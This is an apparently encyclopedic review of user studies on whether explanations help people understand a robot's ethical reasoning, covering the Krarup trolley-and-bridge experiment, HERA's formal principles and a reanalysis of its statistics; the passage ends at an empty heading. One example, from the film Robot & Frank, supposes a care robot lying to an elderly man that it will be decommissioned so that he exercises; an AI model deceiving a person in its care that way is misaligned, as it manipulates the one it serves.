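# User studies of whether explanations help people understand an AI system's ethical reasoning

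## What it means to understand a machine's ethical reasoning

In user studies of machine ethical reasoning, people read or hear a machine's moral judgment, usually with a reason attached, and then answer questions meant to show how they understood it. These studies are part of explainable AI (XAI), a field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Most XAI experiments concern judgments such as whether an applicant should get a loan, but a few concern right and wrong. In these, a robot or a language model gives a verdict (the judgment that an act is permissible or impermissible) and an explanation (text giving the reason for the verdict). The experiments are of practical interest because anyone who takes moral recommendations from a machine, or decides whether other people may take them, needs some idea of what the machine will recommend next.

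Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, introduced participants to a robot that makes moral judgments. In one version, the robot explained in text that it is permissible for a man to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley because "five saved lives is better than one saved life". If a listener knows nothing else about the robot, what does she know about its next decision?

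Less than it first appears, because there are four different things she might have grasped:

- The sentence: she knows what the words mean and could repeat them.
- The verdict: pulling this lever is permissible.
- The reason in this case: the verdict rests on five lives against one.
- The ethical principle: the general rule that, together with the facts and their moral values, settles which acts are permissible.

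The first three concern a single lever. Only the principle applies to a case she has not seen, and the robot's sentence does not state it, so she has to infer it. "Five is better than one" fits a robot that always picks the best outcome, but it fits equally well a robot that counts lives only as long as nobody has to lay hands on anyone. The first is the simpler explanation and probably the better guess, though it could be wrong.

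In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants mostly read correctly what an explanation contained. When a question went beyond it, they often made an assumption about how the explanation worked, without noticing, and answered anyway. Some, for example, took a curve showing how one applicant's score would change with one feature as evidence of how important that feature was. In a follow-up with 316 participants, the researchers therefore scored both whether people understood the information given and whether they recognised an inference that it did not support. Although the study was about credit limits, people asked about a robot's ethical reasoning are in the same situation, with an explanation of one decision and a question about something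 else. A listener who answers "I can't tell from this" may have understood the robot's sentence better than one who answers confidently, but a test that doesn't offer that option can't measure this.

### Three principles and two dilemmas

Krarup and colleagues define three ethical principles precisely enough for a computer to apply. Each principle is a condition on a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A designer first assigns a number, called a utility, to every action and fact. The utility is negative for something morally bad, zero for something neutral and positive for something good. The principles use these utilities in different ways.

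- Act-deontology: a plan is permissible if it contains no inherently bad act. Only the numbers on the actions matter, and each must be zero or higher.
- Utilitarianism: a plan is permissible if it ends in the best reachable outcome. Here the number for an outcome is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that hold in it, and no other reachable outcome may have a higher sum.
- Do-no-harm: a plan is permissible if it causes no bad outcome. A plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect.

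These definitions are simpler than the theories philosophers discuss under similar names. Act-deontology in this form doesn't explain why an act is bad, but relies on a label that somebody else has supplied. The definitions also allow an action to be neutral even when its effects are terrible. Under do-no-harm, someone who stands by during a disaster counts as having caused none of the harm.

The two dilemmas come from moral philosophy. In the lever case, usually called the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A man can pull a lever to switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. If he does nothing, the five die. In the bridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, and the man is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy stranger. He can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger to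 his death in front of it.

In the lever case, Krarup and colleagues assign the five people a value of +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one person +1 or −1. Both pulling the lever and refraining are neutral as actions. Pulling totals 5 − 1 = 4, and refraining totals −5 + 1 = −4. Utilitarianism permits only pulling. Act-deontology permits both, because neither action has a negative value. Do-no-harm permits only refraining, because pulling causes one death, whereas the trolley was already going to kill the five. The bridge case has the same death toll for each choice, but pushing a man to his death is, on the usual view, inherently bad as an action.

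| Principle | Pull the lever | Leave the lever | Push the man | Refrain from pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act-deontology | permissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |

The table shows fairly clearly what a reason could add to a verdict. A listener who hears only that pulling the lever is permissible cannot tell a deontological robot from a utilitarian one, although the two give different verdicts on the bridge case. The reason distinguishes them, but it may not be enough to predict the bridge verdict. The deontological robot explains that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To work out its verdict on the bridge, the listener has to infer that inherently bad acts are forbidden and then assume that pushing someone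 is such an act. If the robot's designer had labelled pushing as neutral, the listener would have the right principle and still predict the wrong verdict.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

An experimenter cannot look inside a listener's head to see whether the principle is there. What the listener has, if things go well, is a mental model: a working idea of how the robot reaches its verdicts. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to treat understanding as a set of abilities, on the ground that abilities show up in behaviour and an experiment can test them. They sort these into six clusters, running roughly from the least demanding to the most:

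- recognizing what an output means
- assessing whether an output is adequate
- predicting what the system will do
- intervening on the system or its inputs to get a chosen result
- explaining why or how the system produced something
- designing such a system

Speith and colleagues' running example is software that ranks job applicants. A hiring manager who can see that an applicant named April came tenth has the first ability but perhaps no other. If April is rejected, she may want to assess whether the ranking was fair, or to intervene by changing her next application. Speith and colleagues note that the order of the abilities is loose, since a person without the relevant background knowledge might be able to explain an output but not judge whether it was appropriate. Which ability matters depends on what the person needs the understanding for.

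Moral philosophy arrived at something similar from a different starting point. Alison Hills set out her account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates it compactly. Her question is what a person lacks who believes that an act is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told her so. Such a person may well *know* that the act is wrong. To understand why it is wrong, Hills argues, she must grasp the reason, and grasping consists of six abilities. Write *p* for the moral claim and *q* for the reason it is true. The person can

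1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion *p* from the information *q*;
4. draw a similar conclusion *p′* from similar information *q′*;
5. given *p*, supply the right reason *q*;
6. given *p′*, supply the right reason *q′*.

The fourth and sixth are the demanding ones because they require the person to handle new cases that nobody has worked through for her. Hills cites, for another purpose, an example that illustrates the difficulty. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man named Peter to argue that some people should take other people's word on moral matters. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at spotting it. He can sometimes see why a particular remark was sexist once somebody explains it, but he is lost again when he meets a new and subtler case. In the terms used above, he has the reason in the case that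 was explained to him but lacks the principle he would need for the new one.

Hills also thinks that people acquire these abilities mostly through practice, and usually can't learn them just by being told. Several experiments in this field give people a sentence or two of explanation and then test for transfer. If Hills is right, a weak result after a single explanation might reflect too little practice as much as a bad explanation.

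Other philosophers think Hills's account leaves something out. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it omits what people learn from first-hand experience. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, questions the shared assumption that moral understanding always means understanding *why* some moral claim is true. Both objections matter for judging moral questions well, but they seem to matter less for understanding a machine. Someone who hears a robot's verdict does not need to know right from wrong to work out what the robot will count as right, and most of her questions are why-questions.

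In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do something), each of which can be shallow or deep. A person who memorises a procedure can carry it out in the setting where she learned it, but deep enabledness includes flexible use in new contexts, which memorising alone does not produce. This is a reason not to test people's understanding of the robot on the lever case if that was the case explained to them.

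### From abilities to tests

Each ability can be tested with a task, but someone who has understood little could still pass it. The tasks below are examples for a utilitarian robot, based on the lists of abilities by Hills and by Speith and colleagues.

| Ability | Possible test | How someone could pass anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the reason | Pick the paraphrase that matches the robot's explanation | Matching words |
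| Restate it | Write the reason without reusing the robot's wording | Swapping in synonyms |
| Conclude in the same case | Read the facts and the reason, then name the verdict | Remembering the verdict |
| Predict in a similar case | Say what the robot would judge about the bridge | Guessing, or consulting one's own moral view |
| Supply the reason for a new verdict | Learn that the robot permits the push, then say why | Repeating the first explanation |
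| Assess | Spot the one verdict in a list that does not fit the principle | Picking the verdict that feels wrong |
| Intervene | Change one fact so that the lever verdict flips | Trial and error |
| Design | Write a rule that reproduces the robot's verdicts on many cases | Listing the cases one by one |

One answer to the intervening task is to put six people on the side track instead of one. A listener who gives this answer has probably understood that the robot is counting people.

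Speith and colleagues address the worry that people can display an ability without understanding anything, for example by parroting an explanation or by guessing correctly when the system has only a few possible outputs. They reply that this isn't really explaining or predicting, so the fault lies with careless tests. An experimenter can require participants to reformulate the explanation and to make predictions across a range of cases. Using more cases does make lucky guessing less likely to succeed, since someone flipping a coin would get one permissible-or-impermissible question right half the time but ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Speith and colleagues also grant that a demanding philosopher could still regard all such measures as fallible proxies. They reject self-report as a test of understanding because a questionnaire cannot separate a *sense* of understanding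 from the abilities that should go with it. Some studies of robot explanations have nevertheless relied on self-ratings.

There is experimental evidence from outside ethics that these abilities do not always occur together. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, adopted the abilities view and asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Highlighting on each chart indicated which part the AI's decision depended on, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 100% down to 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Even with perfectly accurate highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Self-ratings tracked prediction accuracy only in the group with fully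 correct highlighting. The last two findings come from exploratory analyses, so they deserve some caution. A good prediction score shows that a person has found a rule that works on the test items, but researchers need to ask about the rule itself to find out whether it is the one the system used.

### Understanding a principle and rejecting it

Hills's account needs adjusting before it fits machines, because it requires that a person who understands why *p* must herself judge that *p*, and that *p* must be true. On her view, nobody can understand why pushing the man is permissible if pushing him is wrong.

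Suppose a listener is certain that pushing the man off the bridge is murder. After reading the utilitarian robot's explanation of the lever case, she predicts that the robot would permit the push, again because it would save five lives at the expense of one. She also predicts that it would forbid pushing six strangers to save five people on the track. She then objects that the robot should not be used on a railway. Her objection is a good one because she understands the robot's reasoning.

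The adjustment is to change *p* from "pushing the man is permissible" to "the robot judges pushing the man permissible". That claim can be true, and the listener can accept it, whatever the moral facts are. Hills's abilities then carry over fairly easily. Her demand for truth carries over too, so *q* must be the reason that actually produced the robot's verdict. If a machine's stated reason is a plausible story with no connection to how it reached its verdict, a listener who repeats it fluently has understood only the story. Researchers call the match between the stated reason and the actual one faithfulness.

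The opposite case is a listener who already agrees with the robot that numbers settle these questions. He skims the explanation, consults his own view about the bridge, and correctly predicts that the robot will permit the push. His answer doesn't show whether he learned anything from the explanation. Predicting a system's verdict from one's own moral view is called projection, and it is a bigger problem in ethics than with line charts because nearly everyone already has opinions about killing. Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent it by instructing participants to predict the robot's judgment "irrespective of your own moral judgment", though people may not be able to follow such an instruction.

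### Some terms of experimental design

The claim that explanations help people understand is incomplete without a comparison. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, advise researchers to check that a hypothesis ends with a clause like "compared to...". The comparison condition is what the other participants receive in place of the explanation being tested. For a robot's moral judgment, they could receive nothing, the verdict without a reason, or an explanation based on another principle. Each comparison answers a different question, and only the verdict-alone condition isolates what the reason adds.

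In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of explanations from an AI agent, the group that received no explanations skipped the survey statements about whether the explanations had helped. Any study that asks people to rate an explanation will have this problem, because a group that saw no explanation can't provide a baseline rating. Both groups can, however, answer a question about what the system would do next.

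Random assignment means that chance decides which condition each participant gets. The textbook *Research Methods in Psychology* (Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) describes its purpose as making the groups similar on average in everything except the condition. In studies of moral judgment, that includes the views participants already hold. Without random assignment, one group might contain more utilitarians than another.

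In a between-subjects design, each participant goes through one condition, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through every condition, which requires fewer people because participants serve as their own point of comparison. However, one condition can affect responses to the next. A participant who has just read the utilitarian robot's explanation still has it in mind when the do-no-harm robot appears. Researchers address this carryover by counterbalancing, or giving different participants different orders. Six conditions have 720 possible orders, but a scheme called a Latin square uses only six. Counterbalancing spreads the carryover across conditions and helps researchers detect it, but does not remove it.

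Krarup and colleagues used a between-subjects design in which each participant read one of six explanations. This avoids carryover, but it can make ratings hard to compare across groups. The textbook describes an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large the number 9 is on a ten-point scale and another group rated 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Two groups that rate how likely a robot is to permit a push may likewise mean different things by "rather likely".

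## An experiment with the trolley and bridge dilemmas

The 2022 experiment by Krarup and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether people can infer a machine's ethical principle from its explanations. Participants read a robot's explanation of its judgment on the lever case and then predicted its judgment on the bridge case. Their predictions depended strongly on which principle the robot was using. Some participants also read the robot's verdict and reason for the alternative act, but this addition made no statistically significant difference.

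A program generated the explanations from a formal description of the dilemma. Such a program can find several correct reasons for the same verdict, and some reveal more of the principle than others, so how it generated the explanations affects what a reader could have learned.

### How the program finds a reason

The program comes from the HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) project, whose robots can apply several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) give two practical reasons for using more than one. A plan that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and a robot can signal uncertainty or hesitate when its principles conflict. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended HERA's method from single actions to whole plans, and Krarup and colleagues built on that version.

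The program starts from a planning model, which describes a starting state, a goal and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires and its effects. Planning programs use such models to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, for example to route delivery trucks. The ethical version adds utilities for actions and facts. Each principle is a logical condition, and a plan is permissible under that principle if it meets the condition. Here *u* is the utility of a single action or fact, and *U* is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that hold in a state.

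- Act-deontology: *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 for every action *a* in the plan.
- Utilitarianism: *U*(*s*) ≥ *U*(*s′*), where *s* is the state in which the plan ends and *s′* is any other reachable state.
- Do-no-harm: the plan causes no fact *c* with *u*(*c*) < 0.

Only the utilitarian condition needs arithmetic. In the lever case, *U* is 4 for pulling and −4 for refraining, so the program permits only pulling. With *n* people on the side track, each worth 1, pulling scores 5 − *n* and refraining scores *n* − 5, so pulling is better when *n* is below 5. When *n* is 5, both acts score zero and are permissible, and when *n* is 6 or more, the robot permits only refraining. Someone who understands the principle could work out most of this without the numbers.

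The other two conditions ignore the totals, so adding people to either track would not change their verdicts.

After checking a condition, the program could explain its verdict by stating the whole condition with every fact filled in. This would be accurate but tedious, and more so for larger models. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019), by Lindner and Möllney, describes how to find the parts that matter. Its example is a simpler trolley case with one person on each track. Person 1 dies if the bystander leaves the lever alone, and person 2 dies if he pulls it. Even here, the do-no-harm condition for refraining has eight elements: for the death and the survival of each person, whether it is bad and whether refraining causes it.

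If the bystander refrains, person 1 is dead and person 2 is alive. Refraining is permissible if each of these two facts is either not bad or not caused by refraining. That gives four combinations, any of which would make refraining permissible. The robot classifies person 1's death as bad, which rules out two of them, and it can truthfully cite either of the other two. Lindner and Möllney distinguish three kinds of reason that the program can extract.

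| Kind of reason | Definition | Example for refraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | A minimal set of true conditions that guarantees the verdict | Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad |
| Necessary | A minimal condition without which the verdict would reverse | Refraining does not cause person 1's death |
| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | A condition that is necessary and also belongs to a sufficient set | Refraining does not cause person 1's death |

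Another necessary reason is that person 2's survival is not both bad and caused by refraining. This is correct, but hardly anyone would say it. Looking for a necessary part of a sufficient reason excludes it and leaves the one short sentence a person might use. Lindner and Möllney adapt this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes.

The reasons against pulling show that this choice can matter a lot. Pulling is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Both reasons are necessary, so the program could cite either one alone. If it cites only that the death is bad, a listener might think the robot forbids any action that ends in a death. If it cites only that pulling causes the death, the listener gets a much better hint that the robot treats causing harm differently from letting it happen. Both explanations are faithful to how the program reached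 its verdict, but the second seems clearly more useful for predicting its next verdict.

Lindner and Möllney recognise a version of this problem. A listener who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death is a reason to judge an action impermissible, and Lindner and Möllney's method does not address this question. Participants in the later experiment were in roughly this position, since they had to work out the principle from the reason.

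The method's explanations can seem unnatural for other reasons too. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death alone would make it impermissible, so neither is necessary. The program then has no necessary part of a sufficient reason to cite and must use one of the longer kinds of explanation. The lever case avoids this because only one person is on the side track. Some correct reasons also sound odd. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. "I visit you, because visiting is not bad" would satisfy the deontological condition, but the friend would expect to hear something about caring for him.

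A deontological robot that permits pulling the lever may also surprise participants, because in many textbooks deontology forbids it. Lindner and Möllney note that a designer could reproduce the textbook verdict by giving pulling the lever a negative value, on the view that pulling it and killing the person are the same thing. A participant who had learned the textbook version would have to set it aside to follow the robot's reasoning.

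At the end of their paper, Lindner and Möllney mention a user study, then underway, on which kinds of reason best communicate which aspects of a situation. They suspected that sufficient reasons would convey the regularity behind a judgment and that necessary reasons would convey what should have been different. The 2022 experiment instead varied the ethical principle and whether the explanation covered one act or two.

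### Adding the alternative act

Interest in explanations that cover two acts comes from a common view in philosophy and psychology that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. In an old story, for example, someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than, say, petrol stations, but the questioner presumably wants to know why he robs anything.

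In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) tested whether people ask contrastive why-questions about computer-generated plans. Fifteen participants watched three short animations, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They wrote down every question that occurred to them. The researchers classified 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as contrastive why-questions. For the last two animations, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, which probably encouraged questions beginning with "why". But participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were why-questions.

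The most common type of question, with 75 examples, was why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. It is hard to ask "why" about an action without implying that contrast, so the figure partly reflects how the researchers classified the questions.

Their method for answering such questions has five steps:

1. The user asks why the plan contains A rather than B.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must contain B".
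3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which produces a hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model, which produces a hypothetical plan.
5. The program compares the two plans and shows the user the differences.

The user can then ask about the new plan, and keep asking until she is satisfied or gives up. The program must build a whole alternative plan because changing one action often forces changes elsewhere. For example, if a delivery can't use one truck, the other truck may need a different route.

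Krarup, Krivic and colleagues had already combined this method with HERA's moral judgments in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020). Their example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*. A robot looks after an elderly man named Frank, who has grown fond of it. The robot wants Frank to exercise, and it can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. The designer has labelled lying as inherently bad and begging as neutral.

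Suppose the robot plans to lie, and a human moderator asks why it doesn't beg instead. The program forbids the lie, requires the begging and runs the planner again. It then tests both plans against the moderator's chosen principle, here deontology, and extracts a reason for each verdict. It joins the results into one sentence: the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the alternative is permissible because begging him is not bad. The 2020 paper contained no experiment, but it announced user studies to check the assumption that contrastive explanations help people understand the ethics of plans.

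Applied to the lever case, the procedure is almost trivial, because the only alternative to pulling is to leave the lever alone. A non-contrastive explanation gives the verdict and reason for one act, and a contrastive explanation gives them for both. In plain words, the three principles supply these reasons:

| Principle | Pulling the lever | Leaving the lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act-deontology | Permissible, because pulling is not inherently bad | Permissible, because refraining is not inherently bad |
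| Utilitarianism | Permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one | Impermissible, because saving one life is worse than saving five |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible, because pulling causes a death | Permissible, because refraining causes no death |

The contrast adds a different amount of information for each robot. It adds very little for the utilitarian robot, since the reason for pulling already compares the two outcomes. For the deontological robot, it adds that refraining is also fine, which is incompatible with utilitarianism, though a reader who took the reason about pulling seriously already had a good clue. The contrast should help most with the do-no-harm robot. A reader who knows only that this robot forbids pulling because it causes a death might expect the robot to also forbid standing by while five people die, and would learn from the contrastive version that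 it doesn't.

### What participants did

Each participant read one of six texts, one for each combination of the three principles and the two forms of explanation. Participants did not ask the robot questions, so the experiment tested the explanations that the five-step procedure produces but not the back-and-forth it allows.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies, and kept 245 after applying time limits. The group sizes they report add up to 242, with about 40 people per text.

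After reading the explanation of the lever case, participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate four statements about the robot's judgment in the bridge case. They were told to set their own moral views aside, so the task was to predict the robot's judgment. This was fairly demanding because the lever explanation doesn't mention pushing anybody. In terms of Hills's list of abilities, participants had to draw a similar conclusion from similar information, which requires more than following or repeating the robot's reason.

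In the bridge dilemma, only the utilitarian robot permits the push. The deontological and do-no-harm robots both forbid it and permit refraining, so the correct answers are the same for both and the dilemma cannot distinguish between them.

### What the ratings showed

The main result is an interaction between statement and principle (F(6, 944) = 33.452), meaning that which of the four statements participants rated highly depended on the principle behind the explanation they had read.

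An F value compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the variation left over, and it would be around 1 if the factor made no difference. The 6 comes from the four statements and three principles, which is (4 − 1) × (3 − 1). The 944 comes from 242 people giving four ratings each, or 968 ratings, minus the 24 combinations of statement, principle and form of explanation. The analysis therefore treated each person's four ratings as independent, so the exact F value is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. Still, 33 is far above 1. It corresponds to a partial eta squared of about .18, which psychologists usually call a large effect, so the interaction accounts for about 18% of the variation that the other effects in the analysis leave unexplained.

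The interaction is the right result to look at because it means that people who read different explanations expected different verdicts. If one group had given higher ratings to all four statements, this might reflect only a habit of choosing high numbers. If everyone had rated one statement highly, this might mean that most people expect any robot to forbid pushing a man off a bridge. Neither result would show that participants had used the explanation.

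The difference between the groups also makes it unlikely that all participants ignored the instruction and answered from their own moral views. If they had, the groups would have given similar ratings whatever the robot had told them, as long as they held similar views to begin with. Some participants may well have projected their own views.

Krarup and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people understand the robot's ethical principles. "Help" can only mean here that different explanations led to different predictions, because none of the six groups received the verdict without a reason.

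The contrastive explanations did not do detectably better than the non-contrastive ones. The two comparisons that came closest to significance had p values of .07 and .065, just above the conventional threshold of .05. These results are weak evidence for or against a benefit. With about 40 people per text, a comparison between two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

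There are also reasons to expect contrastive explanations to help only slightly in this experiment. The lever case has one obvious alternative, which a reader can probably supply herself, and the utilitarian reason already contains the comparison. The contrast adds most when it tells the reader that the do-no-harm robot will stand by while five people die, but this bears mainly on whether the robot permits refraining on the bridge. A reader who knows that the robot forbids pulling the lever because it causes a death can already work out that it forbids the push. Contrastive explanations would be more likely to help in a dilemma with three or four available acts, where the reader can't guess the intended alternative.

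### Work since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct follow-up. Felix Lindner, who worked on HERA from the beginning, died in April 2023, according to Universität Ulm's page *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*. The page's publication list, which runs to 2022, includes the experiment and its 2020 precursor but no later study of the same question.

Krarup and Long have continued to study explanations of plans, though not moral ones. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 participants to explain why a plan became worse, or impossible, under an added constraint. In one task, a driver delivering meat and cereals had a choice of trucks. They found that people tend to explain such differences by abstraction, which means picking out a detail of the problem without which the difference would disappear. For example,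 if a bridge has a weight limit that only small trucks meet, the limit explains why using a large truck makes the route longer.

This suggests another way to write a contrastive moral explanation. The robot could name the one feature that makes the verdicts differ, instead of placing two verdicts and two reasons side by side. The do-no-harm robot might explain that it would permit pulling the lever if the side track were empty. That is close to what Lindner and Möllney call a necessary reason. No published study appears to have tested whether this kind of explanation helps people predict a robot's moral judgments.

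*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) is closer in subject. It reports an experiment in which participants considered a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, and received advice either with or without an argument for it. The 2022 experiment lacked this comparison. But the researchers asked participants what they themselves thought was the right thing to do, so the answers show how much the advice influenced them but don't show whether they could have predicted what ChatGPT would advise next.

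The best later evidence on contrastive explanations comes from outside ethics. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office, and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the only two relevant parts are that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

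For Winikoff, a contrast shortens an explanation by removing whatever does not distinguish the two options, but in the trolley experiment it lengthened the explanation by adding a second verdict and a second reason. These changes share a name but could easily have opposite effects on a reader, so a benefit in one study would not imply a benefit in the other.

Winikoff recruited participants through Prolific and analysed 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. Each participant saw three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with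 full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17.

The evidence on understanding is much weaker. It comes from a self-rating, which was significantly higher for contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = .041). If the six tests were independent and the contrast had no effect, at least one would still reach significance about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also cites an earlier study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, which found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive explanations and ordinary "why" explanations. However, people who received contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

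People who received no explanations trusted the systems about as much as those who did. In two scenarios, they were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read full explanations. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may lower trust and confidence. He also suggests that a contrastive explanation can fail when it answers a question the reader didn't have. In one pancake scenario, participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, which explained why the robot had used a spatula rather than throwing the pancake into the air, perhaps because they had never expected it to throw the pancake. This mismatch is unlikely in the lever case, where the only alternative is to leave the lever alone.

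## What the trolley-and-bridge results do and do not show

Krarup and colleagues set out to test whether explanations "have an effect" on people's understanding of a robot's moral reasoning, and they conclude that explanations help. That conclusion is stronger than saying explanations have an effect, because a misleading explanation would have one too. To conclude from the ratings that explanations help, we need to know what participants would have predicted without the reason, which predictions were correct, and how participants arrived at them.

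### What the verdict alone could explain

All six groups read a verdict together with a reason, so the verdict may account for many of their correct predictions. Someone who reads that the robot forbids pulling the lever might expect it to forbid pushing the man as well, and would be right even without reading the reason.

Krarup and colleagues reply that participants expected the deontological and utilitarian robots to disagree about the bridge even though both permit pulling the lever, so the verdict on the lever can't explain the expected disagreement. This is a good reply, but it covers only some of the results. The table compares each group with the utilitarian readers who saw the same form of explanation. A positive number means the group thought the robot more likely to make that judgment than the utilitarian readers did. Numbers above about 2.4 or below about -2.4 are statistically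 significant.

| Group compared with utilitarian readers | Verdicts in the two texts | Pushing is ethical | Refraining is ethical | Neither is ethical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological, non-contrastive | Same | −5.79 | 4.34 | 1.40 |
| Deontological, contrastive | Same for pulling, opposite for refraining | −7.44 | 5.62 | 3.44 |
| Do-no-harm, non-contrastive | Opposite | −6.43 | 3.58 | 2.52 |
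| Do-no-harm, contrastive | Opposite for both acts | −6.74 | 6.53 | 2.49 |

Only the first row compares two texts that differ just in the robot's reason. They are identical up to the word "because", after which the reason is either that pulling a lever is not inherently bad or that five saved lives is better than one. Readers given the first reason thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than readers given the second. If the groups were similar to begin with, the reason must have caused this difference. This is the experiment's best evidence that people used what the robot told them.

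In the other three rows, copying a verdict would move the ratings in the same direction as understanding the reason. Refraining is the clearest example because it is an option in both dilemmas. A contrastive text includes a verdict on refraining in the lever case, and a reader can apply it unchanged to the bridge. The differences for refraining are larger with contrastive texts than with non-contrastive ones (5.62 against 4.34, and 6.53 against 3.58), as one would expect if some readers copied the verdict.

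Even the first row leaves open which of the two explanations helped. Suppose that 35% of people expect the robot to permit the push after reading the deontological text, and 65% after reading the utilitarian one. These percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on the missing group:

| Verdict without a reason | Deontological text | Utilitarian text | What the reasons did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
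| 50% | 35% | 65% | Both helped |
| 35% | 35% | 65% | Only the utilitarian reason helped |
| 20% | 35% | 65% | The utilitarian reason helped and the deontological one misled |

The last possibility is plausible. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked people to predict which of two labels an AI had given to each of 89 images. One group of 41 saw only the images. Another group of 46 also saw a map highlighting the parts of each image that had influenced the AI. The maps raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average but lowered it on 33 images. The researchers could identify those 33 only because one group saw no explanations.

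### Do the statistics hold up?

Krarup and colleagues label the numbers in the first table as F values, but several are negative, and an F value can't be negative because it is a ratio of two variances. A calculation from the published figures suggests that they are t values, which express the difference between two groups in units of its standard error. A t value of 2.52 with 944 degrees of freedom gives p = .012. Multiplying this by three, the standard Bonferroni correction for comparing three principles in pairs, gives the printed .036. For the comparisons between contrastive and non-contrastive texts, the printed p values fit t values without a correction. For example, 1.85 gives the printed p of .065 as a t value but about .17 as an F value.

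So the label seems to be wrong and the p values right. If the numbers are t values, they can also be used to estimate effect sizes. The first row compares 41 people with 39, and the differences are about 1.3 standard deviations for pushing and 1.0 for refraining, both large effects for a change of one clause.

The other problem is that the analysis apparently treated each person's four ratings as independent, although they are surely related. Someone who thinks the robot very likely to approve of pushing will probably think it unlikely to approve of refraining. This negative correlation would make the reported F value for the main result, 33.5, too high. But if all four ratings are equally correlated with one another, the correlation can't be lower than −1/3, so F would fall to about 25 at worst. That would still be very strong evidence that the groups differed.

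The comparisons in the first table are even safer, because each uses only one rating per person. But their estimate of random variation comes from all four statements, so they could be somewhat off if people disagreed much more about one statement than another. The three participants missing from the reported group sizes could not produce differences this large.

### Which predictions were correct?

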